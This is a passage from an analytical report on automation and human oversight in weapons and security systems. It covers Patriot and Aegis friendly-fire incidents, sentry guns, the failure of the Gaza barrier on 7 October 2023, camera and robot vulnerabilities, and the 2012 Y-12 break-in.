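According to Hawley, on 2 April Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant that the batteries should prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. When the interceptor neared the predicted meeting point, it switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby, killing the pilot, Nathan White. Hawley believes that the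 crew never knew for certain that it had engaged an aircraft.

The standby rule caused part of the trouble. Under it, people controlled firing with a switch normally used to get ready, so during an apparent attack the officer had to remember that an order to prepare had become an order to shoot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the crews in both accidents had done what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, also said he did not hold the soldiers responsible, according to press reports in the AI Incident Database.

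Hawley traces the accidents to decisions the Army had made years earlier. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where tracks are more ambiguous and mistakes more likely. The Army originally told crews not to use automatic mode, but ballistic missiles leave too little time for anything else, and the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Encouraged by that war, it made automatic operation the norm while cutting its crews' training and experience. Hawley had warned against this course in an unpublished paper in 1992. More than a decade later, an Army investigator told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

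### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

Patriot did well in 2003 at the job the Army gave it. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as definite successes and the ninth as a probable one. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same 30 days. The board gives the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles as 4,000 to 1, though it works out to nearly 4,600 to 1. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or about one flight in 20,500, which would look like an excellent error rate on a data sheet. Yet it engaged only 11 targets, so 18% of them were friendly. The perimeter sensors had the same base-rate problem, but Patriot responded to each false alarm by firing a missile.

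If Iraq had launched 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, friendly aircraft would have been about 0.2% of its targets. The board therefore said that heavy missile attacks would require an automatic design, but that it was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq.

By the board's calculation, the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even an error rate of one in a million would be expected to produce several mistakes. IFF should have caught them, but it performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had gathered the support to fix it. Batteries and other radars also lacked a shared picture of the airspace. The board recommended repairing IFF, giving operators more control over major actions, and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. Corridors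 require no better software because they keep friendly aircraft out of the places where a battery is likely to shoot.

The Army changed its training and added more oversight of decisions to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short for the job, and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when events did not follow the test script.

### The Navy's approach

Comparing Patriot with Aegis suggests that *Hands on the Trigger* overstates its case in arguing that a weapon's design has largely fixed how well people can oversee it by the time it is in service. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) show in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that the two systems have nearly identical modes. Both can identify a track automatically, recommend a target for a person to engage, or fire unless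 someone intervenes.

The two services use those modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that their IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy."

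The worst accident involving either system happened despite a strong human role. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on military accidents, uses the Vincennes as one of four cases to show how flaws in software development and procurement contribute to accidents. The two explanations are compatible, because a system can have the right information and still present it in a way that people under fire misread.

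On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was preparing to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and the cruiser's crew mistook the jet for a cruise missile. Both aviators ejected safely. A minute later the ship fired at another F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it.

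TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation, much of which resembles the British inquiry into the Tornado. IFF was not working properly, and the sailors on watch did not know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed repeatedly. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had problems. Some people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group whose air defence it was running.

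Investigators held the captain responsible because the information he had did not justify firing, although they accepted that his team could not help him regain an accurate understanding of the situation. The Navy later found the same IFF software problem on other ships and says it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident. A person decided to fire, so automation contributed mainly by giving the crew bad information.

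Friendly fire can also happen without automation. On 2 March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian air attacks, and all six crew members survived, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military command for the region. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences and said an investigation was under way. Sources then told The Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). Early reports did not establish whether the American jets had their IFF switched on, but a former pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an attack would not have been justified even if it was off. An Iranian drone had recently killed six American soldiers in Kuwait,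 and the country's forces were on edge. If the early accounts are right, a human pilot mistakenly shot down more aircraft in one incident than Patriot did in the whole 2003 invasion.

### Salvos that nobody could answer

A person who needs five seconds to check each track can check two in the 12 seconds calculated earlier. If ten missiles arrive together, the other eight go unchecked. In approval mode, the system also doesn't fire at those eight unless the operator approves the shots without checking, which adds nothing to safety. More operators would help a little, but they would have to divide the targets among themselves and avoid wasting interceptors on the same one.

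Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defence against such an attack requires a high level of automation. He also warns against trusting the system too little and denying it the freedom it needs. Something close to this happened after the F/A-18 shooting. The Air Force, which had operational control, barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, although ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The restriction did no harm because no more ballistic missiles came, but nobody could have known that when the Air Force imposed it.

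Failing to intercept a missile can kill more people than firing at the wrong target. In February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers after a Patriot battery failed to engage it. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored a tenth as a slightly inexact binary number, so its timing error grew the longer it ran. After about 100 hours the error was about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometre, and the software looked for the missile in the wrong place. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew of the fault and had written a patch, but did not give it priority because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

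The best mode therefore depends on how many missiles are coming and how many friendly aircraft are nearby. Automatic firing makes sense during a large attack in airspace that commanders have cleared, and requiring approval makes sense when thousands of friendly flights pass overhead for each missile. Switching between modes is also risky, because everyone has to know which one is on. Some missiles don't need to be shot down at all. In 2003, Patriot crews left six other Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were likely to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

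### Counter-drone weapons and sentry guns

Airports, prisons and military bases now face a smaller version of this problem, since a small drone can look much like a bird on radar. Suppose a site's radar picks up 300 birds a day and its software wrongly labels 1% of them as drones. If one hostile drone comes in a year, a weapon that fired at everything labelled a drone would shoot at about 1,100 birds for that one attacker, without counting hobbyists' drones. Jamming a radio signal in error may do little harm, but bullets that miss a bird can injure people where they land. Operators also usually have some time to check a target. A drone that flies at 20 metres a second and appears on radar 2 kilometres away takes 100 seconds to arrive.

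A sentry gun aimed at people on foot has even less need to fire by itself. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second takes about nine minutes to cover 800 metres, and someone running at 5 metres a second takes nearly three. An operator can check the camera image, call a colleague and shout a warning through a loudspeaker in that time.

South Korea's SGR-A1 is the usual example of a gun that might fire without an operator. Samsung Techwin developed it with Korea University, and the army tried it out around 2010 in the demilitarised zone, the strip about 4 kilometres wide that separates the two Koreas. It has cameras, heat sensors, a machine gun and a speaker that can ask a stranger for a password. Some public accounts describe an automatic firing mode, but a company spokesman said in 2010 that the gun could watch automatically but not fire automatically. Both could be true if the army's version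 lacked a feature that the designers had planned. There appear to be no public test results showing how often it mistook an animal or a friendly soldier for an intruder.

Engineers at DoDAAM, another South Korean manufacturer, said in 2015 that the original version of its Super aEgis II gun could fire by itself. They said customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so an operator now has to enter a password before the gun can shoot.

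A person on foot in the demilitarised zone may be a defector, a lost civilian or one of the army's own soldiers. A detector that labels a shape "person" cannot tell which, although an army might argue that it does not need to because nobody is supposed to be there. An operator may not know who the person is either, but has several minutes to find out, as long as the gun's cameras and its link to the control room keep working. The remotely operated guns on Israel's barrier with Gaza depended on the same kind of link.

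## Losing a whole system at once: the Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

A remotely operated gun works only if it has power, a camera, a link to a control room and an operator there. Neighbouring guns usually share the link and the control room, so one event can disable them all. Such common-cause failures explain part of what happened on Israel's border with Gaza on 7 October 2023.

### Why backups fail together

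Take two backup systems that each fail 1% of the times a site needs them. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from something they share, such as a power supply. The shared cause disables both systems 0.1% of the time, and each also fails separately 0.9% of the time:

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

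The two systems now fail together about once in 1,000 uses, roughly ten times as often. Adding more backups with the same weakness barely helps:

| Number of backups | All fail together, if independent | All fail together, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Removing shared causes of failure works better than adding more backups. Two backups that share only a fiftieth of their failures fail together about once in 3,400 uses, which is less often than four backups that share a tenth.

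A tenth is a realistic figure for accidental faults. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety equipment, gives designers a scoring method that puts the shared fraction for sensors between 1% and 10%. The usual shared causes are these:

| Shared cause | How it disables several protections at once |
|---|---|
| Power | Cameras, sensors and locks on one supply go off together |
| Communications | Working sensors can no longer reach the alarm station |
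| One control room | Nobody can watch any camera or fire any gun if the operators have to leave |
| One supplier | The same software fault or parts shortage affects every unit |
| Weather | Fog blinds every camera on the line |
| Attack | The attacker aims at whatever the other protections depend on |

The arithmetic does not apply to a deliberate attack, because an attacker who has studied a site does not need to wait for a power cut to disable its systems together. The shared fraction can then approach 100%.

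### A barrier built against tunnels

In 2014 a war between Israel and Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, revealed extensive tunnels into Israeli territory. Israel decided in 2016 to build a barrier against them and finished it in December 2021, according to Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology*. The barrier was about 64 kilometres long and consisted of an underground concrete wall fitted with sensors and a steel fence about 6 metres high fitted with cameras, radar and remotely operated machine guns.

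Most of the money for the barrier went to its underground section. Globes puts the total cost at 3.5 billion shekels. The Jerusalem Post, summarising an investigation by the Israeli broadcaster N12, estimates the budget at 5 billion, of which only 122 million, or about 2.4%, paid for the fence that the attackers later crossed. The underground section seems to have worked. The Defence Ministry says it disrupted more than 30 tunnels and stopped new ones, and the military's inquiries found that it pushed Hamas towards other ways of invading.

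The fence copied the "Hourglass" fence on the Egyptian border, which had worked against migrants. Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Tel Aviv University's Institute for National Security Studies, told Globes that its planners were thinking of a raid in which Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, used a ladder to cross a high fence. The military says the barrier was meant to control mass protests and stop smaller infiltrations, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025).

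According to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, the army's Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza, expected at worst about 70 infiltrators at two places. DW reports a higher estimate of up to eight crossing points. But the military's official count for the day is about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

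A senior officer told N12 that the fence could delay attackers by only 15 minutes, and that its designers had not allowed for explosives or even a tractor. Dany Tirza, a former head of the military's fence administration, blames the attack scenario used in planning, not the construction. In a Hebrew-language article in Globes, he says that planners who expected a tractor would have dug an anti-tank ditch in front of the fence. Senior officers chose the scenarios, and a Defence Ministry directorate built the fence to meet them. The directorate could therefore deliver what the army had ordered and still leave the border open to a larger attack.

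In public, however, Eran Ophir, who led the project, said the fence "prevents overground infiltration". The ministry also spoke of joining the barrier to a "Smart and Lethal Border" with mobile robots and drones. An unnamed officer told N12 that two robots patrolled whenever journalists came and otherwise did nothing. This is only one person's account, but when the ministry replied to N12, it defended the sensors and did not mention robots.

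### Guns and balloons

Towers with remote-controlled machine guns stood every few hundred yards along the fence. Soldiers called them "Roeh-Yoreh", Hebrew for "sees-fires", according to *Failure at the Fence*, a documentary by PBS and The Washington Post. When a sensor raised an alert, a lookout in a control room checked the camera picture, and soldiers there could then fire the gun. Rotem Horowitz, who watched the screens at the Re'im base for two years, said lookouts had to see a weapon and a threat before acting. They usually fired near people to frighten them away.

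This procedure suits a few people walking up to a fence. A lookout following it has little chance against dozens of groups arriving together, for the same reason that one operator cannot check ten missiles in 12 seconds. The guns did work in places on 7 October, and a video shows one near Kissufim firing on a group of approaching fighters.

Surveillance balloons were supposed to cover ground that the towers could not see, but several were out of service before the attack. PBS found that three of seven were awaiting maintenance. A military inquiry led by Colonel Barak Cohen found that only three of five were working, according to Israel National News. Globes reported soon after the attack that all three balloons had stopped working weeks earlier. These counts may cover different stretches of border.

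The balloons carried an old camera model that was out of production, and Horowitz said they worked well only in perfect weather. Sokol (2024) reports in *IDF surveillance troops testify to glitches, neglect, no warfare training* that Roni Lifshitz, who served at the Nahal Oz base for more than a year, said the balloons there were down for most of that time. When she and another former lookout asked about the faults, they were told there was no money for repairs or new cameras.

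The date, a Saturday and a Jewish holiday, was another shared cause. Globes reported that the army had put off the balloon repairs until "after the holidays". The Nahal Oz base had about half its weekday number of soldiers, under a policy that assumed attackers would strike only on weekdays. According to Rimer's opinion article *October 7 failure*, the military had also shut down one of its intelligence systems for the holiday. An attacker who chose that day could benefit from all these gaps at once, and nobody planning each gap separately would have seen how they added up.

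### The first minutes

The attack started at 6.29 a.m. with a heavy rocket barrage. According to The Times of Israel's *Troops recount rockets forced them to hide, blinding the IDF*, drones bombed communication towers, surveillance centres and remote guns, and snipers disabled cameras, which instantly left the border defenceless. The last claim is probably too strong for the whole border. PBS's reporters verified attacks on at least two gun towers but could not tell from the videos how badly the equipment was damaged.

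The inquiry into the fall of the Nahal Oz base, a few hundred yards from Gaza, had body-camera, drone and security-camera footage of almost every moment. The next table combines its findings, from Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, with the record of the General Staff's command centre in Tel Aviv, from Israel Hayom's *Inside Oct. 7's fateful hours* (2025):

| Time | What happened |
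|---|---|
| 6.31 a.m. | A lookout at Nahal Oz spots the first group before it breaches the fence, and reports it |
| 6.33 | A second lookout reports the first explosion at the fence |
| 6.38 | A third reports another breach about a kilometre from the base. The lookouts try to call for mortar fire from a nearby outpost, but communications fail and the outpost is itself under attack |
| 6.42 | The lookouts' commander, Captain Shir Eilat, tells all forces where the attackers and the Israeli units are |
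| 6.48 | The General Staff's command centre receives its first report of an infiltration |
| 7.08 | More than 40 attackers break into the base |
| 7.30 | The command centre knows of 15 infiltrations along the border |
| 9.30 to 10.00 | Most reinforcements reach the south |

The lookouts detected the attack within two minutes and understood it correctly. Their cameras still gave usable pictures nine minutes after the first rockets, so the system around Nahal Oz did not lose all its cameras at once. The loss of the people and links that connected the pictures to a response was far more serious.

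The lookouts' control room was the weakest of these links. The people who watched the sector's cameras worked in one building, and its defence depended on the fence they were watching. Cohen's inquiry found that the control room stood in view of Gaza and that Hamas had collected a lot of information about it. The army had prepared it only for rockets and mortars, and it had one fire extinguisher. The lookouts had no weapons, and one former lookout testified that in an attack on the base they "were supposed to continue sitting in front of the screen". Around noon the attackers set fire to the control room and the room next to it, where 22 soldiers were sheltering, and most of them died. In all, 53 soldiers died at the base, including 16 lookouts.

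Tirza told PBS that the command system for the whole area "was built on one control system", and that the attackers cut it. Helicopters then arrived with nobody on the ground to tell their crews which people were Israeli forces. Ynet reported that power cuts disabled the security cameras at the neighbouring kibbutz, also called Nahal Oz, which had no backup generator because installing one would have needed money from the regional council.

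### Warnings before the attack

The lookouts had reported unusual activity for months. Amit Yerushalmi told a civilian commission that she had watched Hamas training increase from once or twice a month to several times a day. Another former lookout, Margaret Weinstein, said Hamas fighters set off charges near the fence, apparently to see how the soldiers would react. The lookouts passed everything up to their superiors, whose job was to interpret it.

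Cohen's inquiry confirmed that such reports reached the Gaza Division's commanders and its intelligence officer, who did not see them as signs of preparation for an attack. One of the military's main inquiries, published in February 2025, says nobody "saw or detected any sign of this event in advance". The two findings are hard to reconcile, unless the second means that nobody understood the significance of what they had seen.

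The people who built the fence also missed a warning. Hamas tested explosives on it before the attack, and a test one week earlier destroyed a structural beam, according to N12. Southern Command chose not to give the details to the directorate responsible for the fence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border*.

Forty-five SIM cards became active in Gaza between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, but officers at the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, dismissed them because a similar number had been activated a year earlier, according to the agency's own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). At 3.03 a.m. the Shin Bet told the other security branches that the phones, with other signs, could point to an offensive. Its chief then sent a team south, but it was far too small. Ynet's *IDF operations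 chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports that the head of the army's Operations Division ordered two drones to scan the area, but one malfunctioned and the other took off too late.

Lappin reports in *There was no focal point on Oct. 7* that Hanan Gefen, a former commander of the signals intelligence unit 8200, says the reports came in separately and nobody put them together. Invented figures show why this matters. Suppose the chance of a large attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and each of three warning signs is 20 times more likely before an attack than on an ordinary night. One sign alone raises the chance to about 0.2%, which an officer would reasonably dismiss. All three together are 8,000 times more likely before an attack (20 × 20 × 20), which raises the chance to about 44%.

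That calculation assumes that the innocent explanations for the signs are independent. But a Hamas exercise would have produced most of the signs at once, and many officers believed they were seeing one. Combining the reports would therefore have increased concern less than the example suggests, though still more than reading them one at a time.

Giora Eiland, a former head of the army's planning division, argues that probability was the wrong test. Even at a 10% chance of attack, he told Globes, commanders could have woken the troops at 4 a.m., put them in position and kept an unmanned aircraft up for a few hours. If a similar warning came every year, the troops would have to get up early once a year. This is the strongest criticism of that night's decisions because it doesn't require anyone to have known that the attack was coming.

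Commanders were also focused on the wrong threat. On the night before the attack, Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, concentrated on a possible tunnel attack, according to Israel National News. After the attack began, his first question to the division's commander was still about a tunnel.

### Why reinforcements came late

The military had 767 soldiers on the border when the attack began, according to the Spanish-language site Israel Noticias. That would have been about 11 soldiers for each of the 70 expected infiltrators, but there were 5,500 attackers, or about seven for each soldier. The Operations Division's inquiry found that the sector had one company more than the standard required, which shows how completely the standard depended on the expected scenario.

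Hamas's captured plan for Nahal Oz assumed that a tank would take about 15 minutes to arrive, which was also how long the fence was meant to delay attackers. Most reinforcements took three hours or more.

Commanders didn't know where to send the troops they had. The reports of infiltration looked much alike, and a video of an armed pickup truck in the city of Sderot drew many units there. Those units caused a bottleneck that held up movement south until almost 11 a.m. The village of Nirim had ten times as many attackers as Sderot, but troops reached it only after the last attacker had left. The Gaza Division "was effectively defeated for several hours", in the military's words, and its superiors did not realise this at the time.

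Accounts differ on how much of the delay was avoidable. The Operations Division's inquiry, which leaked to Israel Hayom, blamed travel time and the lack of warning, and judged the General Staff's conduct generally good. Ynet's *Can you guarantee it won't happen again?* quotes an internal report saying that the army lost "one to two crucial hours" and that hundreds of troops could have arrived by 9 a.m. instead of 11. The second account deserves more weight because a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman later graded the military's inquiries and, according to Ynet, judged five of them, including the one on the Operations Division, poorly conducted and unfit for learning.

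### Weighing the explanations

The inquiries of February 2025 support the view that the military relied too much on technology. They found that the barrier gave a false sense of security, and that confidence in it led the army to station fewer troops on the border. Dawn (2025) quotes the military's conclusion that it relied too heavily "on intelligence, barriers, and defensive measures alone". This is among the better-founded findings, because Turgeman's panel rated the inquiry into border defence as thorough. In July 2026 the retired general Roni Numa, who was leading a new investigation into the military's handling of Hamas's invasion plan, also criticised an exaggerated reliance on technology in intelligence. According to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), he was shocked that some people had believed speech-to-text software could replace staff who knew Arabic.

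Others blame human decisions. Rimer, a security consultant, writes that the problem was "the human misuse" of technology, and points to commanders who believed that Hamas was deterred and could not breach the fence. The fence's maker says it works only together with soldiers, according to VINnews' *Gaza fence not designed to prevent mass invasion on its own* (2023). General Staff inquiries found that the fence had fulfilled its purpose. These arguments are largely right about the equipment, but an army that treats a fence as impassable is clearly over-relying on it, even if the fence meets its specification.

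The mistaken belief that Hamas was deterred explains more of the failure than any other single factor, because it weakened the fence, the troop numbers and the response to warnings all at once. It led the military to expect a small attack, and the military set the strength of the fence and the number of troops to match. It also gave officers an innocent explanation for every warning. The military had held the outline of Hamas's plan, which it called "Jericho Wall", since 2018, according to N12, yet Halevi first heard of it two weeks after the war began.

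Troop numbers were thin partly because of these beliefs, but also because the army had moved forces to the West Bank. Investigators at Nahal Oz blamed the lack of basic military practice more than the wider concept, according to Israel Hayom (2025). One soldier was guarding the base, the machine guns were in storage, and most of the garrison no longer took up positions at dawn. Those lapses would have been dangerous without any technology, but an army that expected its fence to fail would have had a strong reason to correct them.

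With the same cameras and guns but several more battalions awake nearby, the army would probably have stopped much of the attack. Without the barrier, the same 767 soldiers would probably have done no better. This suggests that the technology did its greatest harm before the attack, by making a small force look sufficient. The evidence is limited because the military mostly investigated itself, and by the time it published its main findings, the prime minister had blocked an independent state commission.

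### The rebuilt fence

In autumn 2026 the Defence Ministry began upgrading the Hourglass fence. The Jerusalem Post lists five changes: stronger gates, engineering work against floods and erosion, secured openings that let troops cross quickly, defences against very low-flying drones, and preparations for better intelligence-gathering equipment.

Drone defences address one way an attacker could disable many towers at once, and secured openings should help troops counterattack. Stronger gates add delay, which helps only if forces are nearby. Better sensors help less, because the lookouts detected the attack within two minutes. The list does not include a second control room, separate communications or a minimum garrison, although the Nahal Oz inquiry recommended a fixed minimum of troops at such bases. The military may be making these changes separately and would have good reason not to publish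 them.

According to The Yeshiva World's *BORDER CONTROVERSY*, critics ask which security doctrine the rebuilt barrier is meant to serve and say work is going ahead before the military has properly learned from three years of fighting. Some in the government have also objected to the project's secrecy. Outsiders cannot tell whether the critics are right without published plans for troops and backup communications.

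Israel has also built a new barrier inside Gaza, along the "yellow line" that a US-backed ceasefire set as a temporary boundary. By July 2026 it was more than 23 kilometres long, according to JNS's *Israel builds new barrier along Gaza's 'yellow line'* (2026). In Israel National News' *Yellow Line trap*, the reserve general Erez Wiener calls the barrier a mistake, arguing that an army that spends heavily on a line becomes static behind it and that fences do not stop drones. Wiener wants Israel to destroy Hamas throughout Gaza instead, so his objection is partly to the policy the barrier serves, but his point about static forces matches the military's own findings.

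### Cameras and robots with the same flaw

Separate sites can share a weakness if they use the same software. In March 2021 hackers broke into Verkada, a Californian company whose customers' cameras connect to its online service. Bloomberg reported that a single administrator's login gave them live video from about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals, jails and schools. A hospital with good locks would still have been exposed. The hackers made the breach public, but an intruder with the same access could have used the cameras to watch the guards.

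Fixing a shared flaw can take years. In September 2021 a researcher disclosed a flaw in cameras made by the Chinese company Hikvision that let an outsider take full control without a password. Hikvision released a fix, but each owner had to install it. Almost a year later the security company Cyfirma examined about 285,000 of the cameras that were reachable from the internet and found that about 80,000 still had the flaw.

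Robots have similar problems and can also infect each other. In September 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. All the affected models used the same built-in encryption key. According to the researchers, an infected robot could find others within range and take them over without human help. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates. The researchers demonstrated the flaw, but nobody is known to have used it against a working patrol.

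With faults like these, close to 100% of failures are shared by every device running the same software, so two such cameras covering one door are no safer than one. A second camera from another brand helps only if its software is different, and Hikvision, for example, has made cameras that other companies sell under their own names.

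## When guards are cut because the machines are trusted: the Y-12 break-in

Israel's army kept fewer troops on the Gaza border because it trusted the barrier there. Organisations usually come to depend on their equipment in this way through small decisions over several years, most of which look sensible at the time. The July 2012 break-in at Y-12, an American uranium plant, shows this process unusually clearly because investigators examined the decisions made in the months before it as well as the events of that night.

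### How dependence builds up

Suppose a company puts sensors and cameras around a warehouse and keeps its night patrol. After a year without a break-in, the manager cannot tell whether the sensors kept thieves away, the patrol did, or no thief was interested. But the patrol costs far more than the sensors and seems to duplicate them. Cancelling it saves money at once, and the next year will probably pass without a break-in too.

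How much security the company gives up depends on how well the sensors, and the people watching them, really perform. Suppose the patrol would notice half of all intruders, whether or not an alarm had gone off:

| Intruders noticed through the alarms | With the patrol | Without the patrol | What the patrol adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (what the manager believes) | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 30% (what actually happens) | 65% | 30% | 35 points |

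The saving is the same in both rows, but the loss is seven times larger if the manager is wrong about the equipment. Cancelling the patrol also removes a good way to discover the mistake, since a guard who meets an intruder when no alarm has sounded has found a fault in the sensors.

Maintenance also tends to fall behind. A broken camera at a quiet site has no visible consequences, so maintenance staff first do the jobs that other departments are complaining about. Meanwhile the site adopts a temporary substitute, called a compensatory measure, such as sending a guard to look whenever the sensor in that zone goes off. This makes the repair seem less urgent, and the camera can stay broken for months. Senior managers may not hear about this if their reports count only the cameras installed and the inspections completed.

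### Why skills fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate tasks because they consider operators unreliable, but leave the remaining operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. The operators must also check that the machine is working, although the company bought it because it does the job better than they do.

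Operators who take over only when something goes wrong get little practice. Bainbridge pointed out that skilled workers may lose their skill after years of monitoring a machine. The first people to monitor a new system can draw on what they learned by doing the work themselves, but their successors cannot. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need human help least often, may require the most spending on training.

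The same is probably true of guards. Over ten years of walking a fence every night, a guard learns which gate rattles in the wind and who normally works late. Guards hired after the patrols ended know the site from a screen, and may never have challenged a stranger at night.

Later studies support Bainbridge, though some skills last better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble recognising a failed instrument and keeping track of their position without a map display. A guard who rarely responds to a real alarm may remember how to drive the patrol car and handle a weapon but be slow to work out what is happening.

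Skills can also fade quickly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the video screen. Working without the software, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. The doctors' task closely resembles that of a guard who watches video with software that marks people, but there seems to be no similar study of guards.

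### The months before the break-in

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It belongs to the Department of Energy (DOE), whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees the contractors that run it. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year and had long been considered one of the country's most secure sites, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

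The site was also replacing its old alarm system with one called Argus. The next table combines the 2012 inquiry with an audit of that project, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015):

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2011 | Staff raise concerns about the maps that Argus shows to alarm operators |
| October 2011 | The list of problems with Argus reaches almost 200, of which 36 are critical |
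| About December 2011 | Y-12 starts switching to Argus, and false or nuisance alarms rise by nearly 25% |
| December 2011 | The NNSA tells Y-12 to plan for less security funding. The guard contractor then ends nightly interior patrols and reduces roving patrols |
| About January 2012 | A fixed camera covering the spot where the protesters later got in stops working |
| May 2012 | An Energy Department review credits the alarm systems with a high probability of detecting intruders |
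| 28 July 2012 | Three protesters break in |

NNSA officials told the inspector general that the agency was reducing funding mainly because of changes in the site's layout and "new and enhanced technology". The contractor's officials blamed budget pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) reports that officials also attributed at least some of the guard cuts to security improvements made after 2008. Shortly before the break-in, the guard contractor announced plans to cut another 70 jobs.

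The cameras and sensors that were supposed to make up for the missing guards were in poor repair. Maintenance staff had to install the new system while maintaining the old equipment, and Y-12 did not hire more of them. Even a modest diversion of technicians can cause long delays. Suppose 24 devices break each month and technicians can repair 24. If a quarter of the technicians move to the installation project, repairs fall to 18 a month and the backlog grows by six a month. After 18 months, 108 devices are waiting, so a camera that breaks then will wait six months for repair (108 / 18).

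Y-12's repair priorities made this worse. The site rated cameras as "security significant", which allowed repairs to wait, while the NNSA's Pantex weapons plant in Texas rated them as critical. Federal and contractor officials received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out whether the faults together had left a whole area exposed.

Y-12 relied on compensatory measures instead. Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of the defence company Lockheed Martin, reviewed the site's security for the Energy Secretary later that year and heard that 60 were in place. If each covered a zone with one alarm a day, and a guard needed ten minutes to check it in person, the checks would take ten hours of guard time a day. An operator with working cameras could check the same 60 alarms in 15 minutes. The measures therefore took up guards' time while the site was cutting guard numbers.

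Some substitutes were also much weaker than the equipment they replaced. Augustine found that occasional patrols, which miss most short intrusions, had replaced cameras meant to watch continuously. One federal official told the inspector general that the site might never repair some equipment because of cost, which would make the substitutes permanent. Officials also believed that under the NNSA's new system of contractor oversight they "could no longer intervene" if the contractor had identified a fault and put a substitute in place.

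### Why the reports looked good

Y-12 tested its security equipment only by checking whether each device was sending a "feed", not whether its other features worked. One feature had failed on a device near the uranium building, and neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff knew how long it had been out. The inspector general did not name the feature, but thought it would probably have exposed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone.

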